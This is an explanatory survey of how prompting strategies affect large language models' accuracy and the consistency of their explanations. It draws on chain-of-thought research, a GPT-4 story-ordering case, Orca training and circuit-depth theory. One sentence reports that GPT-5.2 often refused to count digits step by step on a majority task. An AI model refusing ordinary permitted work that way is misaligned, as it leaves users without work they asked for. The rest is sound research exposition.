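# How Prompting Strategy Changes the Accuracy and Explanations of Large Language Models

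## The instructions compared and how answers are scored

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given passage. A user writes a prompt, which is a question together with any instructions about how to respond, and the model writes a reply that continues from it. A prompting strategy is a way of wording those instructions. For example, a prompt can ask for only the answer, or also for written reasoning before or after it.

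The same model can get the same question right under one strategy and wrong under another. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also included the working for that similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

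### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats this with the longer text. Picking the most likely token every time is called greedy decoding, and many experiments use it because it makes results nearly repeatable. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

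The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, as Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write it:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each token depends on the tokens before it and on nothing after it, and this limits what an explanation can do for an answer. Call the question *x*, the instruction *d*, the written reasoning *c* and the final answer *y*, and let "~" mean that the model draws the item on the left using the probabilities on the right. The two possible orders are:

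- Reasoning first: *c* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*), then *y* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*, *c*)
- Answer first: *y* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*), then *c* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*, *y*)

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) uses the same pair of formulas in slightly different notation. When the reasoning comes first, the text already contains "23 − 20 = 3" by the time the model reaches the answer to the apple problem, and only one addition remains. When the answer comes first, the model has to produce the number directly from the question. What it writes afterwards can't change that number but can be influenced by it. For example, if the model answered 27, it writes its explanation as a continuation of text that already contains 27.

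The instruction *d* can affect the answer in both orders because it comes before the answer in each. Merely asking the model to justify its answer afterwards may therefore change that answer. Sin and colleagues build their method on this effect. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, similarly report that explanations in a prompt's solved examples affect the model's answer even when the model writes its own explanation last. They also tie the rule that later text cannot change the answer to greedy decoding. If a procedure generated several complete replies and kept the best one, the explanations could affect which answer was kept.

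When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can influence the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment.

Masked diffusion language models are an exception to the left-to-right rule. They start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many passes, each time keeping the tokens they assign high probability and blanking the rest. Yu and colleagues explain that such a model can settle the reasoning later in a reply before it settles an answer at the start. These models are still uncommon, and nearly all the evidence on prompting comes from models that write from left to right.

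### Five strategies

The table applies each strategy to the apple problem. The replies illustrate what a model would write if it followed the instruction and made no mistakes.

| Strategy | Sample instruction | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | Give only the final answer, without any working. | 9 |
| Chain of thought | Let's think step by step. | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
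| Explain-then-answer | Explain how to solve the problem, then give the final answer. | Lunch takes apples away and the purchase adds some, so subtract 20 from 23 and add 6. The answer is 9. |
| Answer-then-explain | State the final answer first, then justify it. | 9. Lunch leaves 3 apples, and 6 more make 9. |
| Task-specific plan | Write the starting number, subtract what was used, add what was bought, then state the total. | Start: 23. After lunch: 3. After buying: 9. Total: 9. |

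A direct answer is one with no written reasoning before it. The sample wording comes from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026). A model asked this way may still write out its reasoning.

Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. They chose the name partly because these steps come before the answer, while what people call a solution or an explanation usually comes after it. The sentence "Let's think step by step" comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), who found that the same wording could draw out such steps on many kinds of problem.

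The names overlap, since chain of thought is one form of explain-then-answer, and Ye and Durrett classify it that way. But an explanation that comes before the answer doesn't have to be a series of steps. In one of their tasks, it consists of the two sentences that bear on the question, copied from a passage. A task-specific plan usually puts the reasoning first too, but it also includes the prompt writer's knowledge of how to solve that kind of problem. If a plan beats "Let's think step by step", that knowledge may account for the improvement.

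"Explain your answer" fits neither category, because a model can comply either by reasoning towards an answer or by stating one and then defending it. These replies are very different under the formulas above. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) used a prompt of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Orca 2*, and GPT-4 gave its answer first. Readers therefore have to check the reply as well as the instruction to know which strategy a model followed.

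### Examples, system instructions and built-in reasoning

All the sample instructions in the table are zero-shot, meaning they describe what to do but include no solved problems. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved problems as examples. The terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples, and one-shot meant one. The "learning" is temporary because the examples are only in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters.

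A prompt can demonstrate a strategy through examples without stating it. Wei and colleagues never told the model to reason step by step. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight solved problems in the prompt with the working written out, and the model followed the pattern. In the notation above, the examples are part of *d*. The examples matter when comparing results across papers because a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt also shows the model what a good solution looks like and how to format the answer, while a zero-shot prompt shows neither.

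Instructions can also be given in different places. Developers who build a product on a model usually write a system instruction, which Mitra and colleagues describe as high-level guidance for the model to follow when handling each user's prompt. It is labeled and kept separate from the user's message. In a code sample from Microsoft, the developer's message is "You are a helpful assistant." and the user's message asks how to plan a first programming project. People using the finished product normally don't see the developer's message. A prompting strategy can go in either place. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, describes adding a sentence to a single user message to encourage or discourage reasoning on that turn, without changing the system instruction.

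Many current models also have built-in reasoning, meaning they reason before they reply without being asked. They learn to do this in training, largely through rewards for reasoning that ends in correct answers. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's current guide, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem. Developers who use the models pay for these tokens but cannot read them. On many models, they can set the amount of reasoning effort, sometimes down to "none", although GPT-6.2 Astra does not support that setting.

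Built-in reasoning changes what "answer first" means. Call the hidden reasoning *r*. If a user asks such a model to state its answer and then justify it, and the model reasons before replying, the sequence becomes:

*r* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*), then *y* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*, *r*), then *c* ~ p(· | *x*, *d*, *r*, *y*)

The visible reply opens with the answer, but the model has already written reasoning that could influence that answer. A 2022 result about answer order therefore may not apply to this kind of model, even if the prompt is worded identically.

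### Scoring the answers

Researchers compare strategies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five come up repeatedly:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems, with 1,319 in the test set.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from mathematics competitions.
- BIG-Bench Hard: 27 tasks of logic and language, such as working out dates or tracking objects as they change places.
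- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school to professional level.
- GPQA Diamond: a difficult selection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences.

Accuracy is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Interpreting a score depends on the question format, because guessing gives about 25% on four-option questions but close to 0% on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

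Before a program can mark an answer, it has to find it, which is harder when the reply is a paragraph with five numbers than when it is just "9". Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice, first to get its reasoning and then to get a final answer. The second prompt included that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The program took the first number in the model's reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

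The way answers are scored can change the results. Ariel and colleagues asked models to put the final answer in a box and scored the replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in the required format, while content scoring also accepted a correct answer outside it. One large Qwen model, asked for direct answers on GSM8K, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. Strict scoring would have marked all of those replies wrong, even those with the correct number, and made chain of thought look far more helpful than it was. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, guarded against this by adapting their answer-finding program to each model and dataset. They also tracked where the answer appeared in each output to check that prompts for a direct answer produced it early.

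The gain from chain of thought is a subtraction:

gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy with a direct answer

Gains are measured in percentage points. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when asked directly and 70 with chain of thought, the gain is 10 points. If it gets 55 right with chain of thought, the gain is −5. These are net figures, so a gain of 10 points could mean that chain of thought corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or that it corrected 25 and spoiled 15. The difference might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the method.

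Some papers report relative change instead, which can make a small difference sound large. In one comparison by Sin and colleagues, telling a small Llama model to answer and then justify its answer raised its accuracy on a set of school competition problems from 7.09% to 11.57%. This is a gain of 4.48 percentage points, or 63% in relative terms, but the model still got almost nine in ten problems wrong.

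### Right answers and right explanations

Accuracy measures only whether the answer is right. When a reply also contains an explanation, a grader can check whether the explanation is correct and whether it supports the answer. The apple problem shows that an explanation can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

| Explanation | Final answer | Answer right? | Explanation right? | Do they agree? |
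| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 | 27 | No | Yes | No |
| 23 − 2 = 21, and 21 + 6 = 27 | 27 | No | No | Yes |
| 23 − 20 = 4, and 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is an explanation-answer mismatch, in which the explanation does not support the model's answer. This can easily happen when the model answers first, since it can answer 27 and then work the problem correctly. It can also happen when the explanation comes first. In an example from Ye and Durrett, InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, had to say which of two men was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but then named the man born in 1835.

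In the third row, the explanation fully supports the answer but both are wrong, so a reader who checks only whether they agree will accept the reply. The fourth row, where two errors cancel, is rarer. Wei and colleagues read 50 replies in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and two of those answers were right by coincidence.

Ye and Durrett measured accuracy and two properties of the explanation, consistency and factuality. An explanation is consistent, which the table calls agreement, if a human reader would say that the answer follows from it. It is factual if it is true to the passage the model was given. A factual explanation can still be wrong, because it can report the passage faithfully but contain bad reasoning.

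None of these checks shows how the model reached its answer, because an explanation can be correct and agree with a correct answer without describing the computation that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the chains of thought their method elicits suggest how a model might have arrived at an answer, but that fully characterizing the underlying computation remains an open question.

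Explanations are also harder to score than answers. A short program with an answer key can measure accuracy. Ye and Durrett could write automatic rules for scoring explanations only for an artificial dataset, where they knew the correct reasoning for every question. They read the explanations themselves for their other two datasets.

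## A case report: GPT-4 answers one question under four instructions

In November 2023, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft published an example in which GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, got a question wrong under three instructions and right under a fourth. One of its wrong answers came with a correct explanation. GPT-4 had no built-in reasoning, so any reasoning it wrote before an answer appears in the reply.

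The task was to put five shuffled sentences in order to make a short story, and to give the order as a string of digits. In paraphrase, the sentences were:

1. He was frightened until he learned that she was all right.
2. He often saw terrible crashes, and they always shook him.
3. One day, a call took Bruce to the scene of a crash.
4. Bruce worked for the police, dealing with road accidents.
5. He knew the car at once, because it belonged to his friend Tanya.

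The right order is 42351. The last two columns of the table compare each answer with that order.

| Instruction | What GPT-4 wrote | Answer | Sentences in the right place (of 5) | Pairs in the right order (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | The digits alone | 43152 | 2 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | Five steps, each choosing a sentence, then the digits | 43521 | 2 | 8 |
| Explain your answer | The digits, then an explanation | 43152 | 2 | 6 |
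| Task-specific plan | Notes on the story, the sentences in order, then the digits | 42351 | 5 | 10 |

The chain-of-thought reply went wrong at its second step. After placing sentence 4 first, GPT-4 chose the call to the crash as the "next event". It may have skipped sentence 2 because that sentence gives background rather than an event. Sentence 2 ended up between Bruce recognizing the car and learning that Tanya was safe. Mitra and colleagues point out that the reply leaves out important details behind its choices. Each step names a sentence but gives no reason for choosing it.

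The task-specific plan told GPT-4 to identify the story's theme, look for causes and effects, and consider which sentence could come first. GPT-4 then had to use its findings to arrange the sentences and write the order in digits. At the cause-and-effect step, it wrote that Bruce usually sees bad accidents because of his job. This connects sentence 2 to sentence 4, a link missing from the chain-of-thought reply.

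When told to explain its answer, GPT-4 began with 43152, the same wrong digits it gave in the default reply. It then retold the story in the right order, with the correct number after each sentence. This is an explanation-answer mismatch. GPT-4 had already written the digits by the time it explained them, but it could have added a correction and didn't. The explanation also can't describe how GPT-4 arrived at 43152, because following it leads to 42351.

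### How one wrong order can be better than another

Mitra and colleagues call the chain-of-thought reply better than the default reply, although both are wrong. They don't name a measure and may mean only that the reply shows some reasoning, but the order it gives is also closer to the right one.

Five sentences form ten pairs, and an answer can put each pair in the right or wrong order. The default answer, 43152, reverses four pairs by putting sentence 2 after sentences 3, 5 and 1, and sentence 5 after sentence 1. The chain-of-thought answer, 43521, reverses only two, by putting sentence 2 after sentences 3 and 5. Both answers get zero under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a completely correct order. Counting the sentences in the right place doesn't show a difference between them either, since each answer has two.

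Exact match is a demanding test because five sentences can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. Matching up similar sentences doesn't help, because the sentences of a story share characters and vocabulary. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) reports that ordering sentences by similarity alone recovered 0.8% of five-sentence stories, the same as guessing. All four of GPT-4's replies at least began with sentence 4, the only one that introduces Bruce's job, which leaves 24 possible orders for the rest.

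How good a model looks can depend on the measure. In *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025), a small Qwen model put 85.4% of sentence pairs in the right order but only 33.0% of whole stories. The difference grows with longer lists. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's ordering of events with 1,000 random orderings. For lists of 20 or more, its average rank correlation, which gives credit for nearly correct orders, was at the top of the random range, but its exact-match score was around the middle of the random range, no better than chance.

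### What the example can support

This case shows that GPT-4 could order the story correctly and that it could give a correct explanation with a wrong answer. A single hand-picked example can't show how often either happens. Estimating how often explanations and answers don't match requires grading many explanations.

Mitra and colleagues also publish only one reply per instruction and don't report the sampling settings, so a second run might have given different digits. The default and explain-your-answer replies contain the same digits, which hints that 43152 was a fairly stable direct answer, but two replies are very little evidence.

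Even if every reply were repeatable, the cause of the differences would be unclear. The task-specific plan and the chain-of-thought prompt both put reasoning before the answer, so answer order can't explain why only the plan worked. But the plan is also longer and includes advice on ordering stories, and either might have helped. The explain-your-answer prompt differs from the plan in both of these ways and in answer order. A test of order alone would move the explanation and keep the rest of the instruction the same.

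Mitra and colleagues also tried the four kinds of instruction on a larger set of five-sentence stories from the ROCStories collection. They chart the exact-match scores alongside those of smaller models, but their discussion is about the potential for training small models on specific tasks. The chart's caption swaps the numbers that label the chain-of-thought and explain-your-answer replies, so readers need to match them by description. A larger test like this can show whether the plan works better on stories in general, but it can't separate the effect of the plan's advice from the effect of its length.

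*BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand connected text, makes a simpler comparison, with a model's built-in reasoning turned on or off. On one sentence-ordering dataset, a very small Qwen model got 2.0% of sequences completely right without reasoning and still only 5.1% with it, while its replies grew from about 24 tokens to 515.

### From explanations to a choice of strategy

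The example motivated a training method. Researchers often train a small "student" model on replies from a larger "teacher" model. If the replies are short, they contain the teacher's answers but little of how to reach them.

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Orca*, tried to solve this with explanation tuning. They wrote 16 system instructions, most meant to draw out detailed replies. One told the teacher to think step by step and justify its steps, while another asked for explanations suitable for a five-year-old. They combined these instructions with questions from FLAN-v2, a large public collection. The student, a 13-billion-parameter model, then learned to produce the teacher's reply from the instruction and question. It trained first on 5 million replies from ChatGPT and then on 1 million from GPT-4.

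Two of the 16 instructions, used only for multiple-choice questions, told the teacher to give the correct answer first and then explain why the other options were wrong. A student that learns from such replies is trained to answer directly and justify the answer afterwards.

Orca averaged 41.7% on AGIEval, a set of questions from admission and professional exams. Vicuna, which is the same size and built on the same base model, averaged 29.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of explanations, because Vicuna trained on about 70,000 conversations and Orca on millions of replies. The amount of training data clearly mattered, because a version of Orca trained only on the million GPT-4 replies averaged 37.2%.

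In *Orca 2*, Mitra and colleagues argued that a student model should also learn which strategy suits which task, including when a direct answer is enough. They call this cautious reasoning. The best strategy may also depend on the model. In Microsoft's announcement, they write that a very capable model may be able to answer a complex question directly, while a smaller one may do better by breaking it into steps.

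For the main part of the new training data, they selected 1,448 tasks from FLAN-v2 and sorted them by hand into 23 categories and 126 sub-categories. The tasks in each sub-category were meant to share one system instruction. They used the first Orca's performance to guide their choice of strategy for each task, then wrote detailed instructions to get suitable replies from the teacher. For story ordering, they used the five-step plan from the Bruce example to create 5,000 training samples.

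Before training the student, they removed the detailed instruction and put a generic one in its place. They call this prompt erasing. In the notation used earlier, with *d* for the detailed instruction and *d*₀ for the generic one:

- The teacher writes: (*c*, *y*) ~ p_teacher(· | *x*, *d*)
- The student learns to give that same reply a high probability: p_student(*c*, *y* | *x*, *d*₀)

In the story task, the student is trained on the shuffled sentences and a reply that works through theme, causes and order, but not on the plan. If the plan were always included, the student might learn to reason this way only when told to. Without it, the student has to learn to tell from the question which tasks call for such a reply.

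This idea is plausible, but the evaluation doesn't test it separately. Mitra and colleagues don't report a version of Orca 2 trained on the same replies with the detailed instructions left in. Orca 2's improvement over earlier models could therefore come from better replies, more data or prompt erasing.

### The trained model still depended on its instructions

If Orca 2 had fully learned to choose a strategy from the question, a generic change to its system instruction should have made little difference. Mitra and colleagues tested the model with an "empty" system instruction and with the generic one from training, which they call "cautious". That instruction describes the model as a careful, helpful and ethical assistant but doesn't mention reasoning or steps.

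The table gives accuracy in percent for the 13-billion-parameter version, and changes in percentage points for that version and the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Benchmark | Content | 13B, empty | 13B, cautious | Change, 13B | Change, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 57.97 | 70.88 | +12.91 | +8.83 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 59.14 | 65.73 | +6.59 | +8.49 |
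| MMLU | Questions on 57 subjects | 57.73 | 59.32 | +1.59 | +0.21 |
| CRASS | "What if" questions | 86.86 | 87.59 | +0.73 | +4.01 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Logic and language | 50.18 | 50.01 | −0.17 | −3.13 |
| AGIEval | Admission and professional exams | 49.93 | 48.18 | −1.75 | −1.13 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 83.36 | 79.95 | −3.41 | −3.58 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 82.87 | 79.16 | −3.71 | −4.97 |
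| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 92.85 | 85.31 | −7.54 | −2.69 |

Mitra and colleagues say the cautious instruction gives a small boost on the six reasoning benchmarks (DROP, GSM8K, CRASS, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and RACE). The larger model's average on these rises by 2.4 points, but nearly all of the increase comes from DROP and GSM8K. On each of the nine benchmarks, the scores of both model sizes moved in the same direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The instruction probably works as a cue. It accompanied many carefully reasoned replies during training, so the model may have learned to reason more when it appears.

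Some of the changes may come more from answer format than from reasoning. The "empty" instruction often included formatting directions, and the one for DROP asked for a final answer "without any explanation", which the model may have treated as a request for a direct answer. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about whether arguments are valid, the larger model scored 10.8% with the empty instruction and 50.8% with the cautious one. Guessing between valid and invalid should give about 50%, so it looks more like the model failed to give answers the scoring program could find than reasoned badly. Large drops on other tasks hid this jump in the benchmark's average. Accuracy at tracking three shuffled objects, for example, fell from 46.8% to 34.8%.

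The cautious instruction did the most harm in summarization. With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger model's rate of unsupported statements rose from 10.97% to 29.00%, averaged over three datasets. On meeting summaries alone, it rose from 11.74% to 48.94%. Mitra and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model sometimes extrapolated from the source while reasoning, then put its conclusions in the summary. These conclusions were often true but not supported by the source.

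The first Orca was also sensitive to its instructions, although less so on average. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on AGIEval, where it averaged 41.7% with an empty instruction, 40.3% when told to follow instructions well and 41.6% when asked for a detailed answer. Scores on individual tasks varied more. On 254 algebra problems, accuracy was 27.9% with the empty instruction and 21.3% when the model was told to follow instructions well, a difference of about 17 problems. Some of that difference could be chance because Orca sampled its answers. Picking the best of the three instructions for each task after seeing the scores would have raised the average only to about 42.6%.

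## Theory and interventions: what written steps add to a direct answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. This suggests one reason written reasoning can help. Some problems may take more steps than a model can complete before the first token of its answer, but if it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps.

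### A ball under five cups

At each layer, a transformer computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. It computes each hidden state from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. The final layer's hidden state for the last token determines the probability of each possible next token.

The fixed number of layers in a language model limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before producing the next token. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because each layer processes the question's tokens in parallel. When the model writes a token, that token joins the input, and the model runs through all its layers again with the new information available from the start, so it can carry out more dependent steps.

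Imagine five cups in a row, in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone then swaps the cups in two positions, eight times:

| Positions swapped | 2, 5 | 1, 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's position afterwards | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A model that reasons in writing can produce the bottom row one number at a time, using only the previous number and the next swap. A hundred swaps would take a hundred numbers, but none would be harder to work out.

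To answer directly, the model has to output "3" immediately. It doesn't need one layer per swap, because it can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The first four swaps take a ball from position 2 back to position 2, and the last four take it from 2 to 3. The model works on both halves at once, before it has computed the ball's halfway position, so it has to track where each half would send a ball from any of the five positions. Eight swaps take three rounds of pairing, and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

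With three or four cups, some shortcuts need only a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are, but nobody has found one for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cites a 1986 result by David Barrington, which implies that many other tasks, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be rewritten as shuffles of five or more objects, so a shortcut for five cups would also work for all of those tasks.

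The object-tracking tasks in BIG-Bench Hard resemble the cup game. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Objects | Guessing | Llama, direct | Llama, chain of thought | Qwen, direct | Qwen, chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
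| 3 | 33 | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 58 | 19 | 84 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |

The direct answers are about as accurate as guesses. A lack of layers probably isn't the whole explanation, since the models also do no better than chance with three objects, where a shortcut exists. They may never have learned a method that works without written steps. Models that watch the cup game on video fail even sooner. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), most models were nearly perfect when no cups moved, did much worse after a single swap, and were soon guessing. Any model has enough layers to track one swap, so these failures must have another cause, perhaps difficulty following the movement.

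### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Tokens written first | Problems a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most those in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
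| About log *n* | At most those in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About *n* | All those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one pass through the input, including the cup game, and some others |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly those in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A TC⁰ circuit can have many gates, including ones that check whether most of their inputs are on, but its depth can't grow with the input size. The class NC¹ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, as the pairing method requires. The five-cup game is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can answer it immediately for every number of swaps. Most researchers believe they are different,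 but no one has proved it.

The central result for *t*(*n*) written tokens is:

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

For an input of length *n*, a transformer that writes *t*(*n*) tokens before answering can imitate a simple computer for *t*(*n*) steps. It can solve only problems that a computer could solve with about *t*(*n*) + log *n* units of memory.

For machines with fixed memory, the proof works much like the bottom row of the cup table. The transformer writes the machine's state after each input symbol. To get the next state, it reads the last state it wrote and looks up the next input symbol.

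For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized model that can split its attention evenly among chosen tokens and ignore the rest completely. They also slightly change how each layer rescales its input. The limits don't need these assumptions. In both the positive results and the limits, numerical precision can grow slowly with the length of the text.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead fix the precision and round after every addition, as real hardware does. This makes the limit on direct answers stricter. Without written steps, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s, and it can't solve the five-cup game at every length. This version of the limit doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. With *T* written steps, however, a transformer can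 solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can, because each token can record one gate's output. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, which makes the positive result easier to obtain.

These theorems are about which transformers can exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't show that a model can learn to use written steps well. The limits apply only as inputs grow, so they can't show that a particular short question was too hard to answer directly.

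### Tests on small transformers

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine shuffles of five objects. Accuracy was mostly around 20% without written steps, the same as guessing, but models that wrote out the steps did well even with few layers.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which could explain the improvement. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate results without writing them down or reading them back. On problems that are hard to solve in parallel, these models always did worse than the ones that wrote their steps, and the gap was largest in models with few layers.

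*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that replacing a model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as filler, brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below, regardless of how the model was trained.

Their main test also involved combining rearrangements of five objects, but with 60 possible answers, so guessing is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers that wrote out their steps answered correctly at every length, up to 128 rearrangements. After He and colleagues replaced the steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

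Without written steps, models with more layers could handle more rearrangements, but only up to a limit. Accuracy collapsed at 16 rearrangements with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64. Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

### Tests on large models

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, start from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that can reach a single token. They model a transformer as a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the input is split in two, only two things can pass from the earlier part to the later one: a summary of *a* bits, computed from the earlier part alone, and up to *b* individual tokens that the later part looks up.

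A summary of *a* bits has only 2ᵃ possible values. Given enough different openings, two of them must produce the same summary, even if they call for different answers. Tomlinson and colleagues use this idea to prove that, if *a* and *b* stay fixed, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input on three problems:

- **Majority:** does a string of 0s and 1s contain more 1s?
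- **Triplet matching:** do any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a chosen number?
- **Reachability:** can you get from one point in a network to another by following its one-way links?

A fixed-depth circuit can easily solve majority, so the depth argument doesn't explain why a transformer would fail at it. The BAPO argument explains the failure only if real transformers have this kind of bottleneck.

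Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of size 5 to 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" questions at each size. With built-in reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning effort set to low, medium or high, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with input size. Even without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right on two easier tasks, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two sequences match.

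They also kept built-in reasoning off and asked GPT-5.2 to reason in its reply. On triplet matching and reachability, "think step by step" restored most of the lost accuracy. Reasoning limited to 50 or 100 words helped only partly, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores even at size 101. On majority, counting one digit at a time works in theory, but GPT-5.2 often refused to do it or jumped straight to a wrong total.

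He and colleagues ran their replacement test on four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced it with filler of the same length, and forced the model to answer. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On a 2024 set of harder competition problems, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points.

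Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already finished reasoning when the shuffle took place and only had to find the sentence that stated the answer, so this result doesn't mean that the order of the steps is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning.

A similar pattern appeared when He and colleagues kept only the beginning. For the largest model on the 2024 problems:

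| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part already contained the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

These tests show that the models relied on what they had written, but not that the problems were impossible without it. Nobody knows how accurately a model could answer MATH-500 without written steps, and a model trained to reason at length may do unusually poorly when forced to answer after a page of filler. When He and colleagues put the rearrangement task into words for large models, none scored above 3% with filler. The models did equally badly on two related tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so depth alone can't explain the failures.

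### Right answers behind wrong ones

Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for hidden states that would make a model answer correctly when told to give only its answer. For each question, they:

1. Had the model reason step by step, and saved its hidden state at every token it wrote.
2. Gave it the same question with a direct-answer instruction, swapped in one saved state just before the reply, and checked whether the answer was right. They repeated this for every saved state.
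3. Averaged the states that led to a right answer (*c*⁺) and those that led to a wrong one (*c*⁻), and computed the direction *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻.
4. Asked for a direct answer once more, but first turned the model's hidden state to point in that direction.

The table gives average accuracy over 25 tasks and the average number of tokens per reply.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
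| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct, with the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Direct, with the average "wrong" state | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Direct, with one direction for the whole task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

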